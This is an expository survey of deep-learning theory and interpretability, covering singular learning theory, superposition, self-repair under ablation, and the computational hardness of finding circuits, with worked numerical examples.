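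These theories come closer to explaining what a network has learned. They can predict which directions its units will respond to, or which pattern it will learn next. But these predictions require already knowing the teacher network's weights or the patterns in the data. Theorists can specify these for artificial tasks but not for photographs or text. The predictions also concern groups of units, so they wouldn't show what a particular neuron does.

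### Counting the weights that work

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, asks how many different settings of the weights perform almost equally well. It uses Bayesian statistics. Instead of following one network through training, it gives every setting of the weights a probability in light of n training examples. For the settings near a minimum w* of the loss, Watanabe's central quantity is the free energy:

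F_n = −log ∫ exp(−n L_n(w)) p(w) dw

Here L_n(w) is the average loss on the n examples and p(w) is the prior probability of w. A region with a lower free energy has a higher total probability.

The integral depends on both the lowest loss in the region and the amount of room around it. A setting whose loss is far more than 1/n above the minimum contributes almost nothing, because the exponential is close to 0. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−n L_n(w*)) times the volume of settings whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum. If the volume within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ, this volume is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives, apart from smaller terms,

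F_n = n L_n(w*) + λ log n

The number λ is the learning coefficient. Two models with two weights each show what it measures. The first model outputs w1 x1 + w2 x2, and the second outputs w1 w2 x. The correct output is always 0 for both. If the inputs are independent and have variance 1, the losses are w1² + w2² and w1² w2². The table gives the area of the region where the loss is below ε and both weights lie between −1 and 1.

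| Loss | Area with loss below ε | Area for ε = 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | πε | 0.0003 | 1 |
| w1² w2² | 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)) | 0.22 | 1/2 |

The first loss is 0 only when both weights are 0, while the second is 0 when either weight is 0, so its zero-loss settings form a cross with a much larger area of low loss around it. With 10,000 examples, λ log n is 9.2 for the first model and 4.6 for the second. The logarithmic factor in the second model's area lowers its free energy by a further log log n, or about 2.2.

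Classical statistics assigns every model with d parameters the value d/2, which would be 1 for both models. This works when the loss rises in every direction away from the minimum. A model is "singular" if the loss can fail to rise in some direction, and neural networks are singular because many changes to their weights leave their outputs the same.

The formula also explains why, as data accumulate, probability can jump from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.02 and a λ of 1, while another has a loss of 0.01 and a λ of 5. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 27 and 45, so the simpler solution is more probable. With 10,000 examples, they are about 209 and 146, so the more accurate solution is more probable. The switch happens at about 3,230 examples.

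### Measuring the learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined a version of λ for the neighbourhood of a single trained network and developed a way to estimate it. They start from the trained weights w* and repeatedly take small steps that combine three things: movement down the gradient of the loss, random noise, and a pull back towards w*. This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD. They then average the loss over the points it visits and calculate

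λ̂ = (n / log n) · (average loss nearby − loss at w*)

If many nearby settings work about as well as w*, the procedure easily finds them, so the average loss and the estimate both stay low. With 10,000 examples, n / log n is about 1,086, so an average increase in loss of 0.05 gives an estimate of about 54.

Lau and colleagues checked their method on deep linear networks, for which mathematicians have exact values of λ, and its estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. They then applied it to ResNet18, an image classifier. Higher learning rates, smaller batches of training examples and higher momentum all led to lower estimates of λ and better accuracy on new images, even when the training loss had reached 0 in each case. Nobody knows the true value of λ for ResNet18, so Lau and colleagues rely only on comparisons between similar networks.

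### Stages of training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a small language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. They divided training into five stages using plateaus, where the estimate briefly stopped changing.

They then used other measurements to find out what had changed. In the first stage, the model learned common pairs of adjacent tokens, and in the second, longer common phrases. In the third, it developed attention heads that look at the previous token, and in the fourth, induction heads, which use this information for copying. When the researchers repeated training with different random seeds, the stages occurred at similar points.

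A second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, was trained to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It first learned the best answer that ignores the examples, then learned to use them, and finally specialised in the kinds of examples it had seen in training. Standard measures of the loss's curvature did not show clear boundaries between these stages.

This is evidence that the coefficient tracks real changes inside a model, but Hoogland and colleagues needed separate measurements of the attention heads to discover what the changes were. A rising estimate shows that the model has become more complex by this measure, which could happen in many ways.

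The theory's explanation of the stages is less certain than the observation that they occur. The free-energy formula describes how Bayesian probabilities shift as the number of examples grows, but Hoogland and colleagues trained one network by gradient descent and followed it over time. They motivate their method by analogy with the Bayesian case and say the general connection between the two is still not understood. Earlier research on small networks found sudden changes in both settings. However, deep linear networks also learn in stages, and Saxe's explanation of those stages doesn't involve Bayesian statistics.

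### Doubts about the estimates

The local coefficient is defined only when w* is a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates when they made the pull towards w* strong enough, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the estimates are correct.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out that existing proofs of SGLD's accuracy limit how fast the gradient can grow away from the minimum. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows too fast for these proofs to apply once the network has more than one layer. When the gradient grows this fast, the steps can diverge. For example, ordinary gradient descent on the loss w⁴ with a step size of 0.01 moves from w = 10 to −30, then to 1,050, and each later step is larger still.

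Hitchcock and Hoogland argue that sampling may still work close to w*, where researchers need it. They compared five sampling methods on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters. A version of SGLD that adjusts its step size for each parameter was the most accurate. They say the observed success of these methods still needs a theoretical explanation.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that estimates of the learning coefficient became numerically stable only after the estimator's settings were tuned. Without a known answer to check against, it is hard to tell whether tuning has made an estimate more accurate or merely smoother. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finds the exact value for polynomials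 in two variables, which covers losses such as w1² w2². Transformers have millions of parameters, so researchers still rely on sampling to estimate their learning coefficients.

Unlike the theories of random weights, singular learning theory gives a number, λ, for a particular trained network. It measures the volume of nearby weights that give nearly the same loss. Networks that behave quite differently can have the same λ, so even a perfect estimate of it would not describe what a network does. For example, the model w1 x1 + w2 x2 has a λ of 1 whether it learns to copy x1 or x2.

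### Is a physics of deep learning possible?

Simon and colleagues argue that these and other results are the beginnings of a single theory, which they call "learning mechanics". They want it to derive accurate predictions about averages from first principles, as physics does. Training seems well suited to this approach, because researchers know its equations exactly and can measure every quantity in it. Simon and colleagues think training is hard to explain because it is complex.

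One of the best examples from these theories concerns the sharpness of the loss, meaning its greatest curvature in any direction. Near a minimum, a step of size η on a loss with curvature s multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηs. If s is greater than 2/η, the weights oscillate across the minimum and move farther from it with each step. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20, and a curvature of 21 multiplies the distance by −1.1 at every step. When researchers compute the gradient on all the training data at once, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there, without causing training to fail. Theorists have since shown how the oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions. Their equations closely match the paths that real networks follow, but nobody has explained quantitatively why the sharpness rises in realistic networks.

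Scaling laws are a less complete success. The loss of a large model falls as a power of its size, its training data and the computation used. Engineers use these laws to plan training runs, but no theory can reliably predict the exponents from the data and the architecture. Simon and colleagues consider predicting them a decisive test for any theory of scaling.

Krakauer and colleagues contrast the molecules of a gas with a network's individually trained weights. This contrast is weak before training, when the weights are random and alike. It is stronger after training, although the mean-field theories show that a statistical description can include units that have specialised. Such a description needs information about the task, because the task makes the units differ.

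*Quick Paper Review*, on the forum LessWrong, observes that learning mechanics would describe important aspects of deep learning without being a theory of the whole. A commenter on the review finds existing theory impressive but thinks its "sterility" when applied to the most advanced language models is a sign that researchers are looking in the wrong place, and wants more theory about data.

Simon and colleagues reply to the first kind of criticism by pointing to partial theories that already help engineers, such as μP, and by saying that a theory of language models will take a long time. They agree that a theory of data is necessary and count it as part of their project. This concession is important because signal propagation, which makes firm predictions without any information about the data, predicts only whether a network can train. The theories that predict what the units will learn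 do so for tasks whose structure the theorists chose.

They also expect learning mechanics to fail for many small or hand-built networks, which would include the exclusive-or network, where every weight matters and there is little to average over. For large networks, they propose that learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability its biology. They accept that the physics alone would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning, but it might show when interpretability researchers can rely on their usual assumptions, such as that a network represents features as directions or that a few components carry out each task.

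## Why the parts of a network do not separate cleanly

Researchers who assume that a few components carry out each task also assume that they can study those components without studying the rest. This approach works for many machines, such as cars, where a mechanic can test the battery without checking the brakes.

### Nearly decomposable systems

In 1962, Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

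Suppose units a and b influence each other through weights of 0.5, units c and d do the same, and every connection between the two pairs has a weight of 0.01. Raising a's activation by 1 raises the summed input to b by 0.5, but to c and d by only 0.01. Unit a receives 0.01(c + d) from the other pair, which depends only on the total of their activations. We can therefore study a and b first and add the input from c and d later as a small correction.

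Rathkopf (2015), in *Network representation and complex systems*, calls a system non-decomposable if the behaviour of any part, even over a short time, depends on many other individual parts, and completely non-decomposable if it depends on every other part. His main example is an epidemic. If we divide a population into groups of friends, the spread of infection within each group depends from the start on which outsiders its members meet and whether those outsiders are infected.

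William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, who helped develop the philosophy of mechanistic explanation, accepted that it has a limit. They wrote that researchers have to give up assigning each activity to a particular part when a system's organisation matters much more than the distinct functions of its parts. Rathkopf recommends using measures calculated from the whole network instead. For example, a road's "betweenness" is the share of shortest routes between intersections that include that road. Calculating it requires a map of the whole city, even though it is a single number for one road. Using betweenness improved predictions of traffic in San Francisco and Boston.

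The Hopfield network is completely non-decomposable by Rathkopf's definition, because each unit's next state depends on the states of all the others. Yet we can usually predict where the network will settle from its overlap with the stored pattern. Each unit in the exclusive-or network depends on every unit in the layer below, but we can still say what each one does. The definition counts how many parts affect a given part. It does not measure how hard their combined effect is to describe, which matters more for explanation.

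### Boundaries in dense layers

In a dense layer, every unit receives a connection from every unit in the layer below. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, consider a small dense network with 4 inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units and 1 output. It has

4 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 1 = 336

connections. A proposed part of the network can include or leave out each connection, so there are 2^336, or about 1.4 × 10^101, possible subsets. Most of them compute nothing that a person could interpret. In a sparse network, a unit that connects to only 3 of the 16 units in the next layer suggests where one part ends and another begins. A dense network's graph gives no such hints, and Merry and colleagues conclude that finding its meaningful parts is intractable.

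The number of subsets is weak evidence for this conclusion. Merry and colleagues also discuss a linear regression with 10,000 inputs, each connected directly to the output. It has 2^10,000 subsets of connections, but its parts are obvious because each coefficient gives the effect of one input. A good search doesn't have to try every subset, so showing that no fast search exists requires a proof about the search problem itself. The next section covers such proofs. Trained weights can also create boundaries that the graph lacks, although the clustering measurements described earlier found only modest ones.

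The regression also shows that clean separation is not enough to explain a model. It is true that the 10,000 effects add up, but knowing this gives most people little idea of why the model makes its predictions. Merry and colleagues therefore require an explanation of each part and of how the parts combine. They give such an explanation for PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use. They explain its 12 predictors one by one, combine them into four groups such as demographics and treatments, and then explain how the groups produce a risk. They do not claim that a model without such an explanation is unexplainable.

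### Units that respond to unrelated things

Isolating a single unit may not help if the unit has no single meaning. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that responds to many unrelated features. Neuroscientists call the same property "mixed selectivity". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

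One possible reason is that the network represents each feature by a pattern across several units, called a distributed representation. Suppose two units have activations (0.6, 0.8) when feature A is present and (−0.8, 0.6) when feature B is present. Both units respond to both features, so we cannot assign each unit to a single feature. A later unit with input weights of 0.6 and 0.8 can still separate the features perfectly, because it receives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 from A and −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 from B.

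*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains why features line up with units in some layers and not in others. If we rotated all the activations in a transformer's residual stream and undid the rotation in the weights that read them, the model would give the same outputs, so nothing favours one set of axes over another. A function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes features more likely to align with units during training. Many neurons are polysemantic even in layers with such a function. The paper explores superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, as a possible explanation.

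### Five features in two dimensions

To study superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features and then recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists the values of the features. Multiplying by W compresses them into fewer hidden units, and multiplying by Wᵀ, W with its rows and columns exchanged, expands them again. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. In the training data, each feature was 0 with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training reduced the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on important features.

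One network had five features and two hidden units. When the features were always active, it represented the two most important at right angles and ignored the others. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

If the five directions each have length 1 and lie 72° apart, the matrix WᵀW contains 1 for each feature with itself, cos 72° = 0.309 for neighbours on the pentagon, and cos 144° = −0.809 for the other pairs. A bias of −0.309 exactly cancels what one active feature adds to each neighbour. The table gives the network's outputs when active features have the value 1.

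| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a single feature is active, the network outputs 1 − 0.309 = 0.691 for it and correctly outputs 0 for the others. When two neighbouring features are active, they reinforce each other and the network recovers both exactly. But when features 1 and 3 are active, each gets 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which ReLU turns into 0. Feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309 even though it is inactive.

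A better way of reading the hidden units would not fix this error, because features 1 and 3 together produce exactly the same hidden activations as feature 2 alone with a value of 0.618.

Ablation also gives confusing results. If feature 1 points along the first hidden unit's axis, that unit has no single role, because it responds to all five features, with values of 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. Fixing it at 0 erases feature 1 and also changes the other four. For example, when only feature 3 is active, output 2 is then 0.25, which is larger than output 3, at 0.04.

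### Why rare features share units

The pentagon produces serious errors when certain features occur together, so it is worth using only if this rarely happens. The alternative is to represent two features perfectly and always output the average value of the other three. To show how rare these combinations must be, the table compares the expected total squared error of the two methods, assuming that all five features are equally important and each is either 0 or 1.

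| Chance that each feature is active | Represent two features | Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.47 |

If p is the chance that a feature is active, the loss from ignoring three features is about 3p when p is small. The pentagon's loss from features that are active alone is only about 0.5p. Its large errors require at least two active features, and the chance that any particular pair is active together is p², or 1 in 10,000 when p is 1%. When p is 50%, features are active together so often that the pentagon does worse than ignoring three features.

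This trade-off also depends on ReLU. Without an activation function, overlap between directions always adds error, and Elhage and colleagues show that such a network never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions. When only one feature is active, ReLU removes negative interference, so that interference adds no error. A negative bias lets ReLU remove small positive interference as well.

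Larger networks have much more room for superposition. A space with m dimensions has only m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with m. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the number of features active at once is far smaller than the number of neurons, which is far smaller than the total number of features.

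The toy model shows that superposition can happen and when it is useful. It is weaker evidence about large models, and Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" how far the results generalise. They also found it hard to define a feature. They prefer to define it as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but they admit that this is slightly circular. They assume that each feature has a single direction, whereas *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* reports that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry.

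If the superposition account is right, a network may still have separable parts. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network with superposition is a noisy simulation of a larger, sparser one in which each feature would have its own neuron. Researchers would then need to recover the features before they could study them separately. Sparse autoencoders, which a later section covers, are one attempt to recover them.

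### Parts that compensate for one another

Redundancy causes a different problem. Suppose two hidden units both copy the input, and the output is 1 when at least one of them is on. Ablating either unit alone doesn't change the output, so both seem idle, but ablating both stops the network from working. Testing every pair would reveal this, but 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

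Large language models can also compensate for lost parts, a behavior called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that required facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the score of the model's chosen token. Its total effect is the change in that score when researchers replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt.

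In most layers, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect, even though disruption to later layers could have made it larger. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and some late blocks of neurons that had been lowering the chosen token's score lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect predicted 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated.

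Earlier researchers suspected that dropout caused self-repair, because it would reward a network for having backups. This model was trained without dropout, so self-repair must have at least one other cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in several families of models. They measured it as the head's direct effect on the correct token's score minus the drop in that score when the head is ablated. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token. It was sometimes close to zero and sometimes larger than the head's original effect, in which case the model did better without the head.

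Some self-repair comes from LayerNorm rather than from backups. Before a transformer calculates its final scores, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and enlarges what remains. Suppose the correct token's score is 10 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If the remaining 9.5 grows by 2%, the score is 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. They warn that ablation puts a model into states it may never reach on real input, and that some apparent repair may be a side effect of the ablation.

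In another mechanism, later neurons counteract earlier components. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3 even though no other part has replaced the head's contribution. The ablation correctly measures the head's net contribution, while the direct effect overstates it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found a similar process in GPT-2 small. When three heads that copy names to the output were ablated, two heads that normally counteract such copying accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

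More recent research tries to tell these cases apart. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) presents a method that removes a known set of components and then looks for others whose ablation has a larger effect than before. This method would find the backup in the two-unit example, because removing one unit makes the other essential. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats an ablation as a dose and measures how a component's effects change with the size of the dose. Setting a component to 0 and setting it to its average value can be very different doses.

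*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablations in a vision model with disturbances of the same size that are unrelated to what the ablated block computed. The model's self-repair depended on what the block computed rather than on the size of the disturbance. This is good evidence that self-repair is not always a general reaction to damage, at least in that model.

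Some components seem to have no backup. Rushing and Nanda mention, though they did not test it systematically, that induction heads do not appear to be self-repaired. This fits Wang's result, in which ablating the community that contained these heads nearly eliminated copying.

A small effect from ablation therefore doesn't show that a component did nothing. Rushing and Nanda think searches for circuits can still work, because self-repair is usually partial and a few components matter far more than the rest. The most important ones should stand out even if ablation underestimates them, but researchers may misjudge borderline ones. The answer also depends on whether researchers are asking which component did the work on a given input or which components the network needs to do it, because these may differ.

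### Networks that might have no shortcut

Some people make the stronger claim that the only way to find out what certain networks will do is to run them. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its outcome with much less work than carrying out its steps. The single recurrent unit described earlier is reducible, because when it receives no input, we can predict where it will be after a thousand steps from the sign of its starting activation.

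Sarkar (2022) argues by analogy with physics in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that knowing every part of a system may not be enough to predict it. Physicists know the equations for three bodies that attract one another but have no general solution, so they usually have to calculate the motion numerically. Likewise, knowing every weight in a network does not guarantee a quicker way to find its outputs than running it.

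This shows that a network can be irreducible, not that any particular network is. Some evidence also suggests that shortcuts exist. Sarkar mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone. But two equally accurate networks can make different mistakes, so the smaller one might not predict every output of the larger.

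Even an irreducible network could have useful regularities. Sarkar points out that engineers model many aspects of flowing water with the Navier–Stokes equations, which ignore the individual particles. Similarly, if all of a large network's weights are positive and its activation functions never fall as their inputs rise, then raising an input can never lower the output, however complicated the network is otherwise. Finding the exact output may still require running the network.

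## Why finding a circuit is computationally hard

Computer scientists can often show that a search problem is unlikely to have any fast solution. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024) used such proofs to challenge the common belief in the cognitive sciences that artificial networks offer a shortcut to theories of the mind because researchers can observe and perturb every unit. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) then analysed a wide range of questions about circuits.

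### How computer scientists measure difficulty

Computer scientists ask how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Suppose 100 switches are wired through logic gates to a single lamp.

- A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the steps grow no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as the square. Working out whether the lamp is on for one setting of the switches is an example.
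- A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a proof that someone can check in polynomial time. "Does any setting turn the lamp on?" is in NP, because a setting that works proves the answer.
- A problem is in coNP if every "no" has such a proof. "Is the lamp on for every setting?" is in coNP, because one setting that leaves it off proves the answer is no.
- Problems in Σ₂ᵖ ("sigma-two-p"), the next level up from NP, ask for a choice that works in every case. "Can the first 50 switches keep the lamp on whatever the other 50 do?" is an example. Even after someone proposes a choice, 2^50 cases remain to check.

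A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it is also in NP, as the first lamp question is. Most computer scientists believe no NP-hard problem has such a method, but nobody has proved it, so the hardness results below rest on this assumption or similar ones.

Some hard problems, called fixed-parameter tractable, are still manageable because computing time explodes only as one quantity grows, and that quantity may be small. For example, testing whether any combination of ablations among ten chosen units changes a network's output on one input takes at most 2^10 = 1,024 runs, whether the network has 100 units or a million.

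### Four kinds of circuit

Adolfi and colleagues study plain layered networks and treat a circuit as a set of units. A sufficient circuit gives the same output as the whole network after all other units are removed. It is *locally* sufficient if it does so on a given input and *globally* sufficient if it does so on every possible input. In the exclusive-or network, the circuit made up of the inputs, h1 and the output unit is locally sufficient for (1, 0) but not globally sufficient, because it gives the wrong output on (1, 1).

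A minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit that contains no smaller sufficient circuit. A network can have several minimal circuits of different sizes, so a minimal circuit isn't always the smallest one.

A necessary circuit is a set of units that shares at least one unit with every sufficient circuit, so ablating the whole set breaks all of those circuits. In the earlier network with two interchangeable hidden units, a necessary circuit made only of hidden units must contain both. The definition is useful only for hidden units, because the output unit belongs to every sufficient circuit and is therefore a necessary circuit by itself.

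A patched circuit is a set of units whose activations on one input, when copied into the network's runs on other inputs, make it give the first input's output. In the exclusive-or network, patching h2 alone with its activation from (1, 0) makes the network give the output for (1, 0) when its input is (1, 1). To get the same output for (0, 0) as well, we have to patch both h1 and h2.

### A party inside a network

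To prove that a problem is NP-hard, researchers show that a fast method for solving it would also solve a problem already known to be hard. For sufficient circuits, Adolfi and colleagues use the clique problem, which asks whether a party includes k guests who all know one another. Checking one group of ten guests takes only 45 comparisons, but a hundred guests can form about 17 trillion such groups.

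They turn the party into a network with one input unit, a unit for each guest, a unit for each pair who know each other, and one output unit. The input turns on every guest unit. A pair unit turns on only if both of its guests' units are on, and the output unit turns on only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair units are on.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat all know one another, Dan knows only Cat, and k is 3. The network has 10 units, and its output is 1. We want a sufficient circuit of at most 8 units. Any such circuit must include the input unit, the output unit and three pair units, leaving room for only three guest units. The pairs Ann–Ben, Ann–Cat and Ben–Cat involve three guests, so they fit. Any other three pairs involve all four guests, which makes 9 units. A circuit of 8 units therefore exists exactly when three guests all know one another.

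Finding a small circuit is therefore at least as hard as finding a clique. For a single input, we can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, so the problem is also in NP, which makes it NP-complete.

The construction also shows why the search remains hard in shallow networks. The network always has four layers, one input, one output and connection weights of 0 or 1, however many guests there are. The size of the circuit we ask for grows only with k, and the clique problem is probably not fixed-parameter tractable in k. Limiting both the depth and the width of the network does make the search fixed-parameter tractable, but only because it limits the total number of units.

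### Which questions are hard

The table gives some of Adolfi and colleagues' main results. Ablating a unit here means removing it.

| Question | One input | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most k units? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can ablating at most k units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a patched circuit of at most k units? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
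| Is there a necessary circuit of at most k units? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive every ablation of up to k units from a chosen set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

By contrast, researchers can easily find units that respond strongly to every example of a concept in one list and weakly to every example in another, by running the network on both lists and reading off the activations. Finding which units produce a behaviour *together* is hard.

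Approximation doesn't remove the difficulty. No polynomial-time method can always find a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest possible size, and none can get arbitrarily close to that size in percentage terms, even if greater accuracy is allowed to take more time. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out methods that are wrong in only a few cases, that are right with high probability, or that are always right and usually fast. Ruling out arbitrarily close approximations doesn't by itself rule out a polynomial-time method that always finds a circuit at most, say, ten times the smallest possible size.

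In practice, researchers can translate the NP-complete problems into questions like the one about the lamp and give them to SAT solvers, programs that often solve such questions quickly even though the worst cases are hard. An efficient translation of this kind is unlikely to exist for global sufficiency, because Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than any problem in NP.

### Circuits that pass tests and fail elsewhere

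Searching for a globally sufficient circuit means looking for one that matches the network on *every* input, which has the same form as the question about the two sets of 50 switches. The proof converts a problem about lists of rules into this search. Given rules that together cover every possible case, the problem is to decide whether k of them can cover every case on their own.

The extra difficulty comes from checking whether a proposed circuit is globally sufficient. If this could be done quickly, the circuit would serve as its own proof and the problem would be in NP. For a network with 100 on-off inputs, a million tests would cover only about one in 10^24 of the possible input combinations.

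Adolfi and colleagues argue that this gap partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a simplified account of a network matches it on test data but not on other inputs. The argument explains why researchers settle for local tests and why a circuit that passes them may still fail on other inputs. Only experiments can determine how often that happens.

### The quasi-minimal circuit

Adolfi and colleagues also describe an easier goal, which is to find a quasi-minimal circuit. This is a sufficient circuit with at least one known breaking point, meaning a unit whose removal changes the circuit's output. The rest of the circuit may include units that do nothing.

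To find one for a given input, we can put the units in any order and consider removing them one after another. The output is right before any removals and wrong once every unit is gone, so it must go from right to wrong at some step. A binary search finds such a step by repeatedly testing the midpoint between a point where the output is right and a later point where it is wrong.

Suppose a network has eight units. With the first four removed, the output is still right. With the first six removed it is wrong, and with the first five it is right. Units 6, 7 and 8 are therefore a sufficient circuit, and unit 6 is a breaking point. This took three tests, and a network with a million units would need only about 20. The method works even if the output switches between right and wrong several times, because it only has to find one breaking point.

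The method can return a circuit that is correct but explains almost nothing. If unit 1 is essential and the output stays wrong after its removal, the tests with four, two and one units removed all fail. The method then returns the whole network as the circuit, with unit 1 as the breaking point. Removing the least important units first makes this outcome less likely, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using weights and gradients to choose the order.

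A breaking point can also be trivial. On the input (0, 0), the exclusive-or network outputs 0, and removing one or both hidden units doesn't change that. The output breaks only when the order reaches an input or output unit, because the network cannot run without those.

This easier problem resembles what automated circuit discovery already does. The method that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 goes through a network's components and removes each one if doing so changes the behaviour only slightly. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in the table. Adolfi and colleagues think it often gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would also explain the common complaints that circuits found this way fail on other inputs, contain unnecessary parts, and vary in quality from task to task.

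### Four degrees of minimality

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, rank quasi-minimality lowest on a scale. Their example has two on-off inputs, x1 and x2, and six parts. Part v1 copies x2, v2 and v3 both copy x1, v4 and v5 both compute the exclusive-or of x1 and x2, and v6 is always 0. The output is 1 when an odd number of parts are 1. Since v2 cancels v3 and v4 cancels v5, the output always equals x2.

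| Kind of circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some single part breaks it | all six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | v1 |

A greedy method that removes one part at a time can remove only v6, whatever order it tries the parts in. Removing any other part on its own changes whether the count is odd or even, so the method stops with five parts when one would be enough.

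Stronger guarantees about how minimal a circuit is require more tests. For a network with n parts, binary search needs about log n tests to find a quasi-minimal circuit. A single greedy pass needs n tests, and repeating the pass until the circuit is locally minimal can take about n².

If adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, a property called monotonicity, a greedy pass always ends with a subset-minimal circuit. The six-part network lacks this property, because v1 works alone but v1 and v2 together do not. Hadad and colleagues obtain monotonicity with a different test, which requires a circuit to work for every combination of values that the remaining parts could take within a chosen range. Adding a part to the circuit then only restricts that part to values the test had already allowed, so the circuit still works.

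### Circuits with guarantees

Testing a circuit on every value in a continuous range requires a proof, because there are infinitely many values. Hadad and colleagues get one from a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's output stays within given limits for all inputs in a region. They place the network and the circuit side by side, feed both the same input, and use the verifier to try to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance.

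They compared greedy searches that used this check with greedy searches that tested only sampled inputs. All of the verified circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout a small neighbourhood of the inputs, and the table shows how many of those found using only sampled inputs did.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held | Average size, sampled | Average size, verified | Average time, verified |
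|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled searches took less than a second on average. Their failures are good evidence that a circuit can match a network on test inputs but differ from it on nearby ones, at least in these image models. The verified circuits needed only a few more parts, so the guarantee mostly required more time.

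Whether a circuit stays within the tolerance also depends on the values given to the rest of the network. Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits while fixing the parts outside them at 0 or at their average values. Of the circuits they found, 33% to 63% stayed within the tolerance for every value those parts could take in the chosen range.

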